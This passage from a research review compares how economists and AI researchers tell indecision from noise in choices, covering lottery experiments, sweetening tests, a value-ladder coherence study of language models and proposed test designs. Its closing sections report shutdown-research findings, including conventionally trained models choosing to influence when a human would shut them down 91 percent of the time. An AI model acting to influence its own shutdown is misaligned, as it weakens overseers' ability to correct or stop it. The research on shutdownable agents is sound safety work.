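None of these studies compared a model's refusals with both its logit gaps and its response to sweetening, but the first kidney study allows a rough comparison of refusals with logit gaps. When Gemini 1.5 Pro had to choose between two patients who differed only in having one dependent or two, it split 5 to 5 at temperature 0 and 4 to 6 at temperature 2. When the coin was available at those temperatures, the model never used it for any pair. Once the researchers removed the conversation history, it used the coin every time for two pairs of patients who differed only in their drinking. With the history in place, its forced choices at temperature 1 had been unanimous on every pair of that kind. This only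 hints that a model's refusals may not match its close choices, because the format changed and there were few runs.

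## How have economists told indecision from noise in people?

Economists have good evidence that people sometimes vary their answers on purpose, but they disagree about how much of the variation comes from indecision. A person may mix two options because she can't rank them, or because she prefers the mixture to either one. Noise also explains more of the variation than some early experiments suggested.

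### What each explanation allows

*Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice* (Ok and Tserenjigmid, 2022) sets out when varying answers could come from indifference, indecisiveness or experimentation. Experimentation means occasionally trying an option that the chooser ranks lower. Here P(x, S) is the probability of choosing x from a menu S, x ≽ y means "x is at least as good as y", and x ≻ y means "x is better than y".

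- **Indifference:** the preferences are complete and transitive, and P(x, S) > 0 exactly when x ≽ y for every y in S.
- **Indecisiveness:** the preferences are transitive but may be incomplete, and P(x, S) > 0 exactly when S contains no y with y ≻ x.
- **Experimentation:** the preferences are complete and transitive, and the options chosen most often from each menu are among its best. If x ≻ y, then P(x, S) ≥ P(y, S) in every menu that contains both. If P(x, S) > P(y, S) in every menu that contains both and from which y is sometimes chosen, then x ≻ y.

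An undecided person may pick either of two options, whether the options are equal or incomparable. To tell these cases apart, Ok and Tserenjigmid count two options as equal only if they compare the same way with every other option. The table applies the definitions to the library, the library with a reading room and the wetland. The middle column follows one of their examples.

| Menu | Indifferent between library and wetland | Undecided between the wetland and either library | Experimenting |
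|---|---|---|---|
| Better library, library | Better library 100% | Better library 100% | Better library 90% |
| Library, wetland | 50% each | 50% each | 50% each |
| Better library, wetland | Better library 100% | 50% each | Better library 90% |
| All three | Better library 100% | Better library 50%, wetland 50% | Better library 80%, others 10% each |

Ok and Tserenjigmid prove that three conditions are enough to test for indifference and indecisiveness:

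1. **Chernoff:** if P(x, T) > 0 and x is in a smaller menu S taken from T, then P(x, S) > 0.
2. **Beta:** if P(x, {x, y}) > 0 for *some* y with P(y, S) > 0, then P(x, S) > 0.
3. **Condorcet:** if P(x, {x, y}) > 0 for *every* y with P(y, S) > 0, then P(x, S) > 0.

Here x and y are both in S. Choices fit indifference if and only if they meet Chernoff and Beta, and fit indecisiveness if and only if they meet Chernoff and Condorcet. The undecided chooser in the table fails Beta. She sometimes takes the old library over the wetland, and sometimes takes the wetland from the full menu, so Beta requires that she sometimes take the old library from the full menu. She never does, because the better library is there. Condorcet doesn't require her to take the old library from the full menu, because she never takes it over the better one.

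### How noise can pass these tests

The definitions of indifference and indecisiveness depend only on whether a probability is zero, so a chooser who gives every option some chance always passes the test for indifference. The experimenting chooser in the table passes it as if all three options were equal. The Luce model, which gives each option a fixed positive weight and chooses in proportion to the weights, also passes. The softmax is a Luce model if the logits stay the same in every menu.

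If a researcher treats very small probabilities as zero, a noisy ranking may look like indecision. Suppose the better library has a score of 2.5, the wetland 0 and the old library −2.5. A softmax at temperature 1 picks the better library over the old one 99.3 percent of the time, and picks the old one from the full menu 0.6 percent of the time. If probabilities below 1 percent count as zero, the chooser appears undecided between the wetland and either library. But adding the reading room raises the library's chance against the wetland from 8 to 92 percent, so the sweetening almost completely reverses the choice.

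This is an instance of a general result. In a threshold Luce model, the chooser ignores options whose weights are too far below the best one's. Ok and Tserenjigmid prove that such choices always fit both indecisiveness and experimentation. They prove the same for random utility models in which each option has a fixed value plus bounded noise, drawn independently from the same distribution for every option. They therefore take a failed test to rule out the explanation being tested as the only cause, but choices that pass may have another cause.

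The tests can sometimes separate indecision from a mixture of rankings. A mixture fits indecisiveness only if it meets a further condition: whenever every ranking puts something in the menu above x, some single option must be above x in all of them. Suppose the town could also save half of each site, and a chooser switches between two rankings:

- library, compromise, wetland
- wetland, compromise, library

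The chooser sometimes picks the compromise over the library and sometimes picks it over the wetland, but never picks it when all three are offered. Someone who couldn't rank any of the three would sometimes pick it even then. But this difference would disappear if the chooser had a third ranking, even a rarely used one, that put the compromise first.

### Asking the same question three times in a row

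If people's tastes drift, or they make occasional mistakes, their answers might vary when a question is repeated after many others. It is less obvious why their answers should vary when the question is repeated immediately. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, tested this by having 80 students choose between lotteries for money.

Some questions were easy, such as a choice between $4.25 for certain and a lottery that paid less than a dollar three times in four and $4.80 otherwise. The hard questions had no obvious winner, such as a choice between a lottery that paid $1.90 three times in four and $3.85 otherwise, and one that paid 80 cents or $4.70 with equal chances. The students first answered each question several times, with the repetitions far apart. Later they answered seven of the questions three times in a row, and the researchers told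 them in advance that the questions would repeat. Only one randomly chosen round counted for payment, so nobody could gain by combining payoffs from different rounds.

Ninety percent of the students changed their answer to at least one question when the repeats were far apart, and 71 percent did when the repeats were consecutive. In the consecutive round, between 33 and 48 percent changed their answer to any given hard question, compared with at most 6 percent for an easy one. In the earlier round, 29 percent paid five cents at least once to let a simulated coin decide. When asked afterwards, most of those who had varied their answers said they had done so deliberately, often to hedge.

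The researchers conclude that deliberate randomization is the main cause. This conclusion depends on their stated assumption that a person's momentary tastes stay fixed during consecutive repeats. If people evaluate the options afresh at each repeat, noise can explain the changes. Telling people about the repeats may also have suggested that they were expected to vary their choices.

Deliberate randomization also doesn't have to come from indecision. Under standard expected utility theory, the value of a mixture of two lotteries lies between the values of the two, so nobody should strictly prefer the mixture to both. In other theories, a cautious person with complete preferences may like the mixture best because it is never very bad from any point of view. In their overview *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2022) accept both this explanation and incomplete preferences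 as possible. They also describe evidence from a German university admissions system that asked applicants for several rankings at once, of which only one, chosen at random, would count. About 14 percent submitted inconsistent rankings without any strategic reason.

### How much does an option have to improve?

Agranov and Ortoleva's later experiment, in *Ranges of Randomization*, measured how far an option could improve before people stopped mixing. This resembles a sweetening test with many small steps. The options were an even chance of $20 or nothing and a guaranteed amount that rose from row to row. In each row, people gave a number from 0 to 10 that set the probability of receiving each option.

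A person who follows expected utility should mix in at most one row, the one where they are indifferent, because they would prefer any larger certain amount. But 79 percent of the 148 participants mixed over a wider range in at least one of the three questions of this type. In the $20 question, those who mixed over a range did so from $5.30 to $11.90 on average.

The researchers doubt that noise explains ranges this wide, because noise should matter little once the two options differ clearly in value. The answers were also orderly, shifting steadily towards the certain amount as it rose. But a noisy ranking also predicts a steady shift, while incomparability predicts a range of amounts over which the odds of choosing the certain option barely change.

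People who gave both options at least a 40 percent chance in more than one row did so over an average of $2.70, about two fifths of the full range, which averaged $6.60. If the log-odds had changed at a constant rate with the amount, this near-even stretch should have been only about a fifth of the full range. The difference hints that the chances stayed nearly flat in the middle, but the two averages cover different groups of people, and a preference for hedging could also produce a flat middle.

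### Incomplete preferences under uncertainty

Economists have also designed choices for which theories of complete and incomplete preferences make different predictions. In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), Cettolin and Riedl did this with bets on events of unknown probability. Someone might think the chance of drawing a red ball is anywhere between 30 and 70 percent. Under Truman Bewley's theory, she prefers one bet to another only if it is better at every probability she considers possible, so a bet on red and a bet with a known 50 percent chance of winning are incomparable for her.

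Cettolin and Riedl let participants choose a risky bet, a bet on an uncertain event, or a 50-50 gamble between the two, and about half chose the gamble. In the first experiment, about half made choices that can't be explained by any theory that assumes both complete preferences and certainty independence. Certainty independence means that mixing two options in the same proportion with the same certain outcome doesn't change which is better. Cettolin and Riedl argue that mistakes and distorted probabilities can't account for the pattern.

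A theory that keeps complete preferences but drops certainty independence could still explain the result, so a second experiment tried to separate the two explanations. Adeney (2026) reports in *Motivating Mixtures* that the behavior of about 16 percent of participants fitted both incomplete preferences and a preference for randomizing. The original estimate of one half is therefore better read as an upper estimate of the share who were undecided.

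*Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2023) sets limits on what very general theories of complete preferences can explain, rather than relying on one such condition. It treats choices outside those limits as signs that a person can't rank the options. Most choices that didn't fit the standard theory of expected utility also fell outside these wider limits. The people who made them also tended to randomize deliberately, which supports a link between randomizing and indecision but doesn't show that indecision causes every case of randomizing.

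### Choosing several options, or none

Economists can also let people report indifference or indecision directly. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) let 138 people choose as many options as they liked from 50 menus of gift cards. One menu later determined the actual reward. People who had chosen everything on it received a random item from it. Those who had chosen only some items could pick one at the end, but lost money if they picked one they had left out.

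These rules discourage people from listing an option they consider worse. About 72 percent of the participants came close to following a single ranking, and 83 percent of those had at least one tie in their ranking. But everyone had to choose something, so some of the apparent ties may be pairs of gift cards that people listed together because they couldn't rank them.

Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024), in *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, added the option to put off any decision at a small expected cost. They showed 308 people 15 menus of lotteries five times each. If someone switched between two lotteries, the researchers could count the pair as a tie, but only if the tie fitted a consistent ranking across all the menus. They treated putting off a decision as a failure to decide.

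About a quarter of the participants followed one ranking through all 75 decisions, and about half of those participants' rankings included at least one tie. So some varying answers are compatible with indifference. People rarely put off a decision, and did so mainly when the lotteries were complicated or none was clearly best. This doesn't show that indecision was rare, since an undecided person could avoid the cost of putting off the decision by picking either lottery.

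The participants also became more consistent without any feedback. By the last round, 57.5 percent of them made choices that fitted a strict ranking, nearly twice as many as in the first. Some of the early variation may therefore have come from people still working out what they wanted.

The wording of an option to avoid choosing also affects how often people use it. Agranov and Ortoleva describe an experiment in which people could answer "I am not sure what to choose" and receive one of the options at random. Participants gave that answer less than 10 percent of the time, although many people randomize when an experiment offers a coin or a mixing scale.

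### The case for noise

If noise causes the variation, people should vary most on close pairs and steadily less as one option becomes more attractive. The experiment with consecutive repeats seemed to count against this, because differences in expected utility predicted little once the researchers controlled for which questions were hard. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) found in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?* that controlling for difficulty had largely meant controlling for closeness, since the expected values of the two lotteries differed by at least 15 tokens in every easy question and by at most 7.25 in every hard one.

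The researchers added 30 new pairs that fell between the old easy and hard ones in difficulty. In their first experiment, 103 people answered 37 questions four times each, with other questions in between. The researchers estimated each person's attitude to risk from 20 separate questions and used it to calculate how far apart the options were in value. People varied their answers in 50 percent of cases on the old hard pairs, 16 percent on the new pairs and 1.5 percent on the old easy pairs.

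This is strong evidence that closeness in value matters. But across individual cases, the estimated difference in value accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in consistency. Other causes and errors in the estimates could both contribute to the rest. Indecision could also produce a similar pattern if people find close pairs harder to compare.

The same people then chose an explicit mixture for each pair by picking an urn with zero to four balls for each lottery. If they had been trying to produce that mixture in the repeated questions, the proportions of their choices should have matched those in the urn. When people picked an urn with balls for both lotteries, the proportions matched in only 15 percent of cases.

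An exact match is a demanding test, because someone who wanted an even mixture and mentally tossed a coin each time would get exactly two of each lottery in only 37.5 percent of sets of four. Even so, independent draws from the chosen mixtures should have matched about 40 percent of the time. In 61 percent of these cases, people picked the same lottery all four times, compared with about 25 percent expected from independent draws. Apparently, most people who like a mixture when it is offered don't create one across scattered questions.

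Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that some people like to randomize when explicitly given the option. This preference seems weak when randomizing costs something. In their third experiment, people chose a costly coin flip only 4.5 percent of the time, and 165 of 221 never did.

Adeney tried to separate noise, a preference for mixtures and indecision in one experiment with 900 people. Participants first mixed two lotteries, either with a slider or by choosing between them ten times. They then mixed one of the original lotteries with the mixture they had made. Someone who preferred the mixture should choose it outright. If the weights in the first mixture reflected a noisy preference, the weights in the second should lean the same way. Someone who couldn't rank the lotteries could skip both questions and receive an undisclosed mixture.

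About 76 percent of the usable answers in the main version fitted noisy choice, and 15 percent fitted a preference for mixtures. People skipped only 9 percent of the first questions. Those who skipped usually answered the related question later, which is not what Adeney expected from people who couldn't rank the options.

The 76 percent figure overstates the evidence for noise. The scoring counts every even mixture as noisy choice, whatever the person did next, and even mixtures made up about 40 percent of the answers that fitted. Without them, about 65 percent of the answers fit, compared with 55 percent by chance. Someone who can't decide might also choose an even mixture. Adeney acknowledges that skipping probably understates uncertainty, because people tend to prefer answering and may dislike an undisclosed substitute. The experiment is better evidence against a widespread preference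 for mixtures than against indecision.

### Which designs carry over to a language model?

Most of these designs have a counterpart for language models, but memory and incentives work differently.

| Design used with people | Counterpart for a language model | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats far apart | Separate calls, or token probabilities | A model that reasons still needs many traces |
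| Repeats in a row | Several questions in one conversation | Earlier answers influence later ones |
| A range of amounts | The choice probability at each amount | The model receives no money |
| Menus of three options | The same menus in shuffled orders | A longer list can change the model's logits |
| Choosing several options or none | The same answers, listed separately | Nothing penalises a careless answer |
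| A costly coin flip | A coin-flip option | The cost may mean nothing to the model |

Separate calls to a model share no memory, which rules out some explanations that complicate human experiments. The model can't balance its answers across calls, and it can't become more consistent through practice the way the participants who saw each menu five times did. It could still deliberately randomize within a single call, though the coin-toss answers Jang and colleagues collected suggest it would do this badly.

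To copy the consecutive repeats, a researcher has to ask the question three times in one conversation. Suppose a model picks the library 60 percent of the time in separate calls. If its three answers in a conversation were independent, they would all agree in 0.6³ + 0.4³, or 28 percent, of conversations. Much more frequent agreement would suggest that the model repeats itself, and much less frequent agreement would suggest that it deliberately varies its answers. Neither result would show whether its first answer reflected a preference.

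When a model answers in one token, a researcher can read the token probabilities instead of repeating the question. This makes it practical to raise a sum of money in small steps and look for a range where the choice probability stays flat. Tests for a probability of exactly zero don't carry over to models, because the softmax never produces zero, so a researcher should look at how much the probabilities change as well as which options fall below a cutoff.

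Payments and costs have no clear counterpart for language models. Economists use them so that people lose money by answering carelessly or insincerely, but a model that "pays" five cents for a coin flip loses no real money. Promising a real outcome may not help either, since Zhou and Ackerman found that models did no better work for outcomes they ranked highly. A researcher can make a choice consequential by having the model carry out the task it picks, but that doesn't attach a penalty of known size to declining to choose.

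## What pattern would count as indecision rather than noise?

The best sign of indecision would be an improvement that settles one choice but doesn't affect another. A model that can't rank the library against the wetland would always pick a library with a reading room over the same library without one, but would pick either library over the wetland only about half the time. Finding this pattern would rule out the most familiar kind of noise, in which the model has a single ranking with equal noise in every choice. It would not prove that the model lacks a ranking, because switching between two rankings can produce the same pattern.

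### The pattern in three choices

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) describes a rule, called Maximality, that leads to this pattern. An agent following it never chooses an option if it prefers another one on offer, and it chooses at random among the rest. Suppose the agent prefers the better library to the old one but has no preference between either library and the wetland.

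| Choice | Probability of the first option |
|---|---|
| Better library over library | 1 |
| Library over wetland | 0.5 |
| Better library over wetland | 0.5 |

With all three on offer, the agent picks the better library or the wetland, and never the old library.

No model that gives each option one score and adds equal noise, such as Bradley-Terry, can fit these three numbers. The proof is short:

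1. Under equal noise, the choice probability depends only on the difference between two scores. It is 0.5 when the scores are equal and rises as the difference grows.
2. The library and the wetland split evenly, so they have the same score.
3. The better library and the wetland also split evenly, so they have the same score too.
4. The two libraries therefore have the same score, and the agent should choose evenly between them. But it always picks the better one.

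The exact numbers aren't essential, because maximality doesn't fix the odds of the random choice. The library could beat the wetland 60 percent of the time. If the better library also beats it 60 percent of the time, the softmax must again give the two libraries the same score. The better library can also lose to the old one occasionally, since the softmax always gives it some chance of losing. If it wins 95 percent of the time, equal noise requires the reading room to raise the library's share against the wetland from 50 to 95 percent. Ok and Tserenjigmid repeat their test of rationality at every cutoff, so they don't have to decide which small probabilities count as "never".

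The pattern violates strong stochastic transitivity. It satisfies moderate stochastic transitivity, which requires a choice probability of at least 0.5, and the triangle inequality, which requires at least 1 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.5.

Exact halves complicate this slightly, because an even split counts as "at least 0.5" in both directions. If the old library beats the wetland half the time, and the wetland beats the better library half the time, then even weak transitivity requires the old library to beat the better one at least half the time. This is another form of the small improvement argument, because under the weak condition an even split counts as a tie, and ties must be transitive. But the problem disappears if the two halves become 0.6 and 0.6, or 0.50 and 0.51. A small enough difference can't be detected from any finite set of answers, so in practice only the failure of strong transitivity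 matters.

A mixture of rankings can produce the pattern exactly. The better library always beats the old one, so it must come first in every ranking that has any weight. That leaves three rankings:

- better library, library, wetland, with weight a
- better library, wetland, library, with weight b
- wetland, better library, library, with weight c

The library beats the wetland only under the first ranking, so a is 0.5. The better library beats the wetland under the first two, so a + b is also 0.5. Therefore b is zero and c is 0.5, which means only an even mixture of the first and third rankings fits. This mixture also gives the same choices when all three options are on offer. So we can't tell from the frequencies of these choices whether a model switches between rankings or has no ranking of the pair.

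The weight b is the fraction of rankings that put the wetland between the two libraries. Adding the reading room raises the library's share by b. Since b can't be negative, the reading room can't lower that share in a mixture where every ranking puts the better library above the old one.

Indecision can also produce consistent choices. Cullen and colleagues define a lack of preference by random choice, partly because some choices have no status quo, but they mention an alternative definition on which an agent lacks a preference if it would stick with the status quo. A model that followed the alternative rule might save the library every time if the prompt said that the town already funded it, with or without the reading room. Failure to respond to an improvement is therefore a better sign of indecision than an even split, and the prompt should not present either option as the current arrangement.

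### Turning the pattern into a test

A researcher could look for the pattern in six steps, starting from a pair on which the model's choice is close:

1. Ask about the pair in both orders and with the labels swapped.
2. Read the logit gap and remove the position bias. If the model reasons first, sample whole traces and use the log-odds of its choices instead.
3. Repeat the question in several wordings.
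4. Improve the library in small steps. At each step, measure how strongly the model prefers the new version to the previous one, and how much the gap against the wetland changes.
5. Improve the wetland in the same way, and compare both options with other rivals.
6. Ask again with "equal", "can't compare" and "need more information" as possible answers.

The third step matters because a model's answers to value questions depend heavily on how the researcher asks them. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) found large selection bias and volatility across prompts with every scoring method it used. If the researcher uses the same wordings for every version of the library, much of this variation cancels out when they compare versions.

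The fourth step compares two slopes. The slope within a kind is the log-odds of choosing one version of the library over the previous version. The slope across kinds is how much the log-odds of choosing the library over the wetland rise when the new version replaces the previous one. If the noise is equal, the two slopes must be the same. If the options are incomparable, the slope across kinds should be close to zero over some range, even though the slope within the kind is clearly positive.

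If improving a library raises its share of choices against a wetland, but by less than against another version of the same library, that is weaker evidence of indecision than no rise at all. Two versions of one library differ in a single detail, so the better one is obvious, while a library and a wetland have little in common. A model might have one complete ranking and still choose more noisily between unlike options, as people did when they compared rectangles of different shapes. In that case, the library's share should rise slowly from the first improvement, rather than staying flat and then rising.

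Suppose the model chooses each new version of the library over the previous one 82 percent of the time, a difference of 1.5 in log-odds. The table shows how often it might then choose the library over the wetland. The middle column assumes that each improvement raises the library's log-odds against the wetland by a fifth as much as against the previous library. The last column assumes that the library and the wetland remain incomparable through the first three improvements.

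| Improvements to the library | Equal noise | One ranking, hard comparison | Incomparable at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 82% | 57% | 50% |
| 2 | 95% | 65% | 50% |
| 3 | 99% | 71% | 50% |
| 4 | Over 99% | 77% | 82% |
| 5 | Over 99% | 82% | 95% |

A single improvement easily separates equal noise from the other two, but not those two from each other. Even after two improvements, a researcher would need about 180 sampled answers for each version for an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise from 50 to 65 percent. Reading the logits removes this sampling error for one-token answers, leaving mainly the variation between wordings.

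The fifth step checks whether the flat response comes from the pair rather than from one option. As the noisy wetland example showed, a large standard deviation for one option can make the choice insensitive to improvements in the other, but not to improvements on both sides. Comparing the library with other rivals provides a further check. If the reading room makes no difference against a museum or a school either, the model may be ignoring it whenever it compares the library with something else.

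The last step comes after the others because a longer list of answers could change the choice. If a model doesn't answer "can't compare", that is only weak evidence that it has a ranking, because the models Hosseini and colleagues tested almost never recognised open comparisons between bundles.

The table below sets out what each explanation predicts. "Gap" means the log-odds of choosing the library over the wetland, with position bias removed.

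| Explanation | Swap order, read gap | Change wording | Improve library in steps | Improve wetland, try other rivals | Allow declining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak preference, equal noise | Small gap | Gap stays small | Gap rises as fast as between two libraries | Same result everywhere | Mostly still chooses |
| Exact indifference | No gap | Still no gap | Same rise, from the first step | Same result everywhere | "Equal", until one option improves |
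| Position habit | Answer follows position or label | Habit may change size or direction | Normal rise | Normal rise | May favour one place in the list |
| One very noisy option, the wetland | Small gap | Gap stays small | Gap hardly rises | Better wetland barely beats old one, or settles the choice | No clear prediction |
| One ranking, hard comparison | Small gap | Gap may vary | Slow, steady rise | Slow rise on both sides, faster against similar rivals | May say "can't compare" |
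| Switching between rankings | Gap reflects the mix of rankings | Mix may change | Flat until the library passes the wetland in some ranking | Can be flat on both sides | Mostly still chooses |
| Incomparability | Often near zero, but a default can decide | Split may shift arbitrarily | Flat over a range, then rises | Flat on both sides, normal against comparable rivals | "Can't compare", even after a small improvement |

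A position habit can accompany any of the other explanations, but its row describes a model that also has an ordinary preference. Only switching and incomparability predict that improving either option won't change how often the model chooses it.

### The value-ladder study

Ajayi and colleagues have come closest to running the sweetening part of this test on a large scale. They call each set of seven versions of an outcome a ladder. In the ladder shown in their slides, the original outcome is that a human is happy for ten minutes. The lowest step is a faint flicker of contentment, and the highest is happiness more intense than anything the person has felt before.

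Each model produced 3,000 seven-point curves, one for each pairing of 100 ladders with 30 fixed rivals. The researchers tested 16 model configurations, nine without reasoning and seven with it.

| Measure | Average | Lowest and highest configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Model picks the better of two steps on the same ladder | 97.3% | 90.8% and 99.4% |
| Curve against a fixed rival never falls | 59.5% | 10.1% and 80.1% |
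| Curve shows a statistically significant rise | 77.2% | 58.0% and 89.6% |

About two in five curves fell at some point, and 22.8 percent showed no detectable upward trend. The researchers interpret the falls as incoherence. If a model picks step 4 over step 3, step 3 over the rival, and the rival over step 4, its choices form a cycle.

If the falls are real, neither switching between rankings nor a single noisy ranking explains them. When the model picks a better step over the previous one 97 percent of the time, any mixture of rankings, and so any random utility model, allows the better step's share against a rival to be at most three percentage points lower than the previous step's.

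This also affects how to interpret the lowest score, 10.1 percent, which came from GLM-4.5 Base, a model without the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Ajayi and colleagues say this result strongly supports the view that such a model is a superposition of many personas. But if every persona preferred the better step, mixing them could never make a curve fall. The personas might disagree about which step is better, but the low score alone doesn't show that they do, and the researchers didn't measure this model's choices within ladders.

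### Are the falls incoherence?

The test for falls is very strict for a model whose choices are near even. With 20 independent answers per step, the standard error near one half is about 0.11, so a flat curve would show no apparent fall only about once in 560 tries. An agent that followed Maximality and had an even chance of picking each of the seven steps over the rival would almost always count as incoherent.

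That calculation doesn't apply directly to the study, which ran the models at temperature zero. For one-token answers, its 20 trials were ten near-identical repeats in each order, so they add much less sampling noise than 20 independent answers would, but also provide much less information.

Temperature zero causes a different problem. If a model's logits for the two options are almost equal, a trivial difference in wording can decide which is higher, and the model will then give the same answer every time it sees that wording. If the wording at each of seven steps tipped the choice like a fair coin toss, only eight of the 128 possible sequences of answers would never fall, so about 94 percent of such curves would fail. Some of the falls could therefore come from arbitrary choices between options that the model can't rank, like the reversals that Benavoli and colleagues describe in people.

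The ladders change the wording as well as the value. In the researchers' example, GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose between the steps of the happiness ladder and saving one alligator from death. Its rate of choosing happiness dropped between steps 3 and 4, and again between steps 6 and 7. Step 4 is the original short sentence, while its neighbours are much longer descriptions. Step 7 adds details such as laughter and tears. These drops may reflect the style of the descriptions more than the amount of happiness.

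To screen out badly written ladders, the researchers asked GPT-5.5 whether each step of 146 candidate ladders cleanly varied the intended property. Nine ladders passed on all six steps, 22 failed, and 115 were inconclusive. The researchers kept inconclusive ladders that passed two other checks, so at least 91 of the final 100 had not clearly passed this one. They acknowledge that models may not be able to tell some neighbouring steps apart.

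They also define two checks for whether a fall in the curve is due to chance. One resamples the answers to estimate how often a curve would avoid falling, and the other counts only falls between steps whose confidence intervals don't overlap. But they report no results for either check. Both would also treat the repeats as independent, which exaggerates how much is known about each choice.

The trend test has the same weakness. If a curve is at 0.5 for six steps and at 1 for the last, the test would show a significant rise, with a p-value of about 0.005. But at temperature zero, a model could produce this curve by answering "A" throughout, except at the last step, where it changed its answer in one order and repeated the new answer ten times.

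### Flat near one half, or flat near zero and one?

A curve without a trend is a sign of indecision only if it stays near one half. If the rival always wins, the curve stays at zero. That curve would count as coherent because it never falls, and it would also be among the 22.8 percent without a trend.

The paper doesn't report how many of the curves without a trend were near one half, but its averages set some limits. For Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, 80.1 percent of the curves never fell, and only 58.0 percent rose significantly. At least 22 percent therefore neither fell nor rose significantly, so they must have been almost constant. Given how decisive the choices were, most of these curves were probably near 0 or 1.

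Across all configurations, 40.5 percent of curves fell at some point and 77.2 percent rose significantly overall, so at least 17.7 percent did both. Those curves look more like an ordinary preference disturbed by the wording of particular steps than like indecision, because the model responded to the improvements.

Constant curves may also help to explain why reasoning seemed to make models more coherent.

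| Model | Curves that never fall, without and with reasoning | Curves with a significant rise, without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% and 58.2% | 86.1% and 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% and 74.3% | 82.3% and 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% and 58.6% | 77.2% and 66.3% |

In all three models, reasoning reduced the number of falls but also the number of clear rises. Both changes could occur because reasoning pushes more choices to 0 or 1, without making the underlying values more consistent.

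The falls were more common on some subjects than others, and the researchers argue that noise therefore can't explain them. Without reasoning, models avoided a fall in 38 percent of curves about personal freedom and 68 percent of those about life and species. But noise has more effect where options are close in value, so its effects would also differ between subjects. Incomparability might also be more common on contested subjects. The categories are small, with three ladders on personal freedom, four on life and species, and only one on religion, which also had a low percentage.

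The same ladders could test indecision better. The researchers would need to choose rivals that are close to the original outcome in each model's preferences, read the logits, and write several versions of each step. They could then check whether the gap stays flat for a few steps before it rises.

### Separating switching from incomparability

If the gap does stay flat on both sides of a pair, a researcher still can't dismiss the possibility that the model switches between rankings. Chawla and colleagues found that several rankings often predict choices better than one.

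Having the model answer all three questions about the two libraries and the wetland in one reply would help distinguish a mixture of two rankings from arbitrary choice. If the model draws one of the two rankings in the even mixture, it will pick both libraries over the wetland or neither. If it chooses arbitrarily and independently, it will pick exactly one library over the wetland in half of the runs. In a quarter of all runs, it will pick the old library over the wetland and the wetland over the better library, even though it prefers the better library to the old one, so its choices will form a cycle. With a 6-to-4 split, this would happen in 24 percent of runs.

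An absence of cycles would be weaker evidence, because the model may just be staying consistent with its earlier answers. The researcher could check this by writing a randomly chosen first answer for the model and seeing whether later answers follow it. If the model answers in one token, the conversation contains the same text whether the researcher wrote the answer or the model sampled it, so any consistency has to come from that text.

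Asking about different things afterwards would be more informative. After saving the library, a model might favour a school over a forest and a clinic over a beach. That would suggest its first answer had committed it to ranking people's needs above nature more broadly. If the first answer affected only later questions about libraries and wetlands, the model would just be repeating itself.

*Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* gives some reason to doubt that each conversation starts with a well-organised set of values. It found that standard prompts did not produce the correlations between values that people show, even within one session. But a model could follow one ranking throughout a session without its values correlating as people's do, so this is only weak evidence against switching.

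A choice that involves a small loss might better separate indecision from noise. Cullen and colleagues describe a condition under which an agent that lacks a preference between two outcomes won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. Suppose the town will toss a fair coin to decide whether to save the library or the wetland. The model can instead give the library a 90 percent chance, but whichever site is saved will then lose a little of its funding.

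A model with no ranking of the library and the wetland should refuse, because accepting would make both outcomes worse without getting it anything it prefers. A model that draws a ranking each time should accept when the library ranks far above the wetland and refuse when the ranking is reversed. If it draws the two rankings equally often, it would accept about half the time, and would do the same if the offer favoured the wetland. A near-tie in a single ranking would also lead to refusals, but the sweetening steps should already have ruled that out. The main weakness is that the condition describes how a competent agent should behave, and a language model may not behave that way.

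Adding a compromise option, such as saving half of each site, could also help, as in the earlier example of a chooser with two rankings.

The reasons a model gives are a less reliable guide. A model that sometimes defends its choice by talking about children and sometimes about birds doesn't necessarily have two rankings. Cullen and colleagues trained a model to choose at random, and it gave a confident reason for whichever option it had picked. In a simple game, pressing a button gave it access to a more valuable coin. When it pressed the button, it explained that the coin was worth more. When it didn't, one of its explanations was that pressing would bring no immediate advantage in collecting coins. The prompt asked for the answer before the reasoning, so the reasons could easily have been produced to fit the choice.

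Reasoning that comes before the choice is better evidence than reasoning given afterwards, especially if the researcher can edit it. Suppose the researcher changes the opening of the reasoning from children to birds. If the model's choices change across many pairs of buildings and habitats, the opening may select a ranking. If only the choice under discussion changes, the opening may just decide a choice that the model has no settled way to make.

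### Training a model to choose at random

Cullen and colleagues train an agent to have no preference about when someone shuts it down. They give it the same situation many times, without memory of earlier rounds, and reduce its reward when it repeats a run length. Because the agent can't deliberately alternate between lengths, its best policy is to choose one at random and then do as well as possible within that length.

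They trained Llama 3.2 3B this way. In 1,000 test scenarios, it pressed the button that extended the run 436 times and left it alone 564 times. When it pressed the button, it always took the more valuable coin, which matches random choice among options that no other option beats. The coins differed in value by between 1 and 25, yet the choice of length stayed close to even in most scenarios.

In the earlier experiments by Thornley and colleagues, simpler agents also produced the three-choice pattern, but only when the researchers combined results from separate agents. Each agent was trained in a different small grid, and none faced all three choices.

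One objection is that training a model to choose at random doesn't show that it lacks a ranking. It may have learned a rule for this type of question, much as a person with a favourite might agree to toss a coin. The objection doesn't defeat the proposal, because Thornley and colleagues say their claims are only about behaviour. But it matters to someone who finds the same pattern in an ordinary model and wants to know the cause.

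Choices that require giving something up can partly distinguish indecision from noise. In a first test by Cullen and colleagues, the trained model chose to influence when a human would shut it down 47 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent for a conventionally trained model. A model that had only learned to toss a coin whenever shutdown came up would also score about 50 percent. In their later results, the average probability of giving something up to influence shutdown fell from 0.62 to 0.30 in a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 in a Llama model. Both final figures are well below 0.5, so coin-tossing is a less likely explanation, though a model that fully met the condition would never give anything up to influence shutdown.

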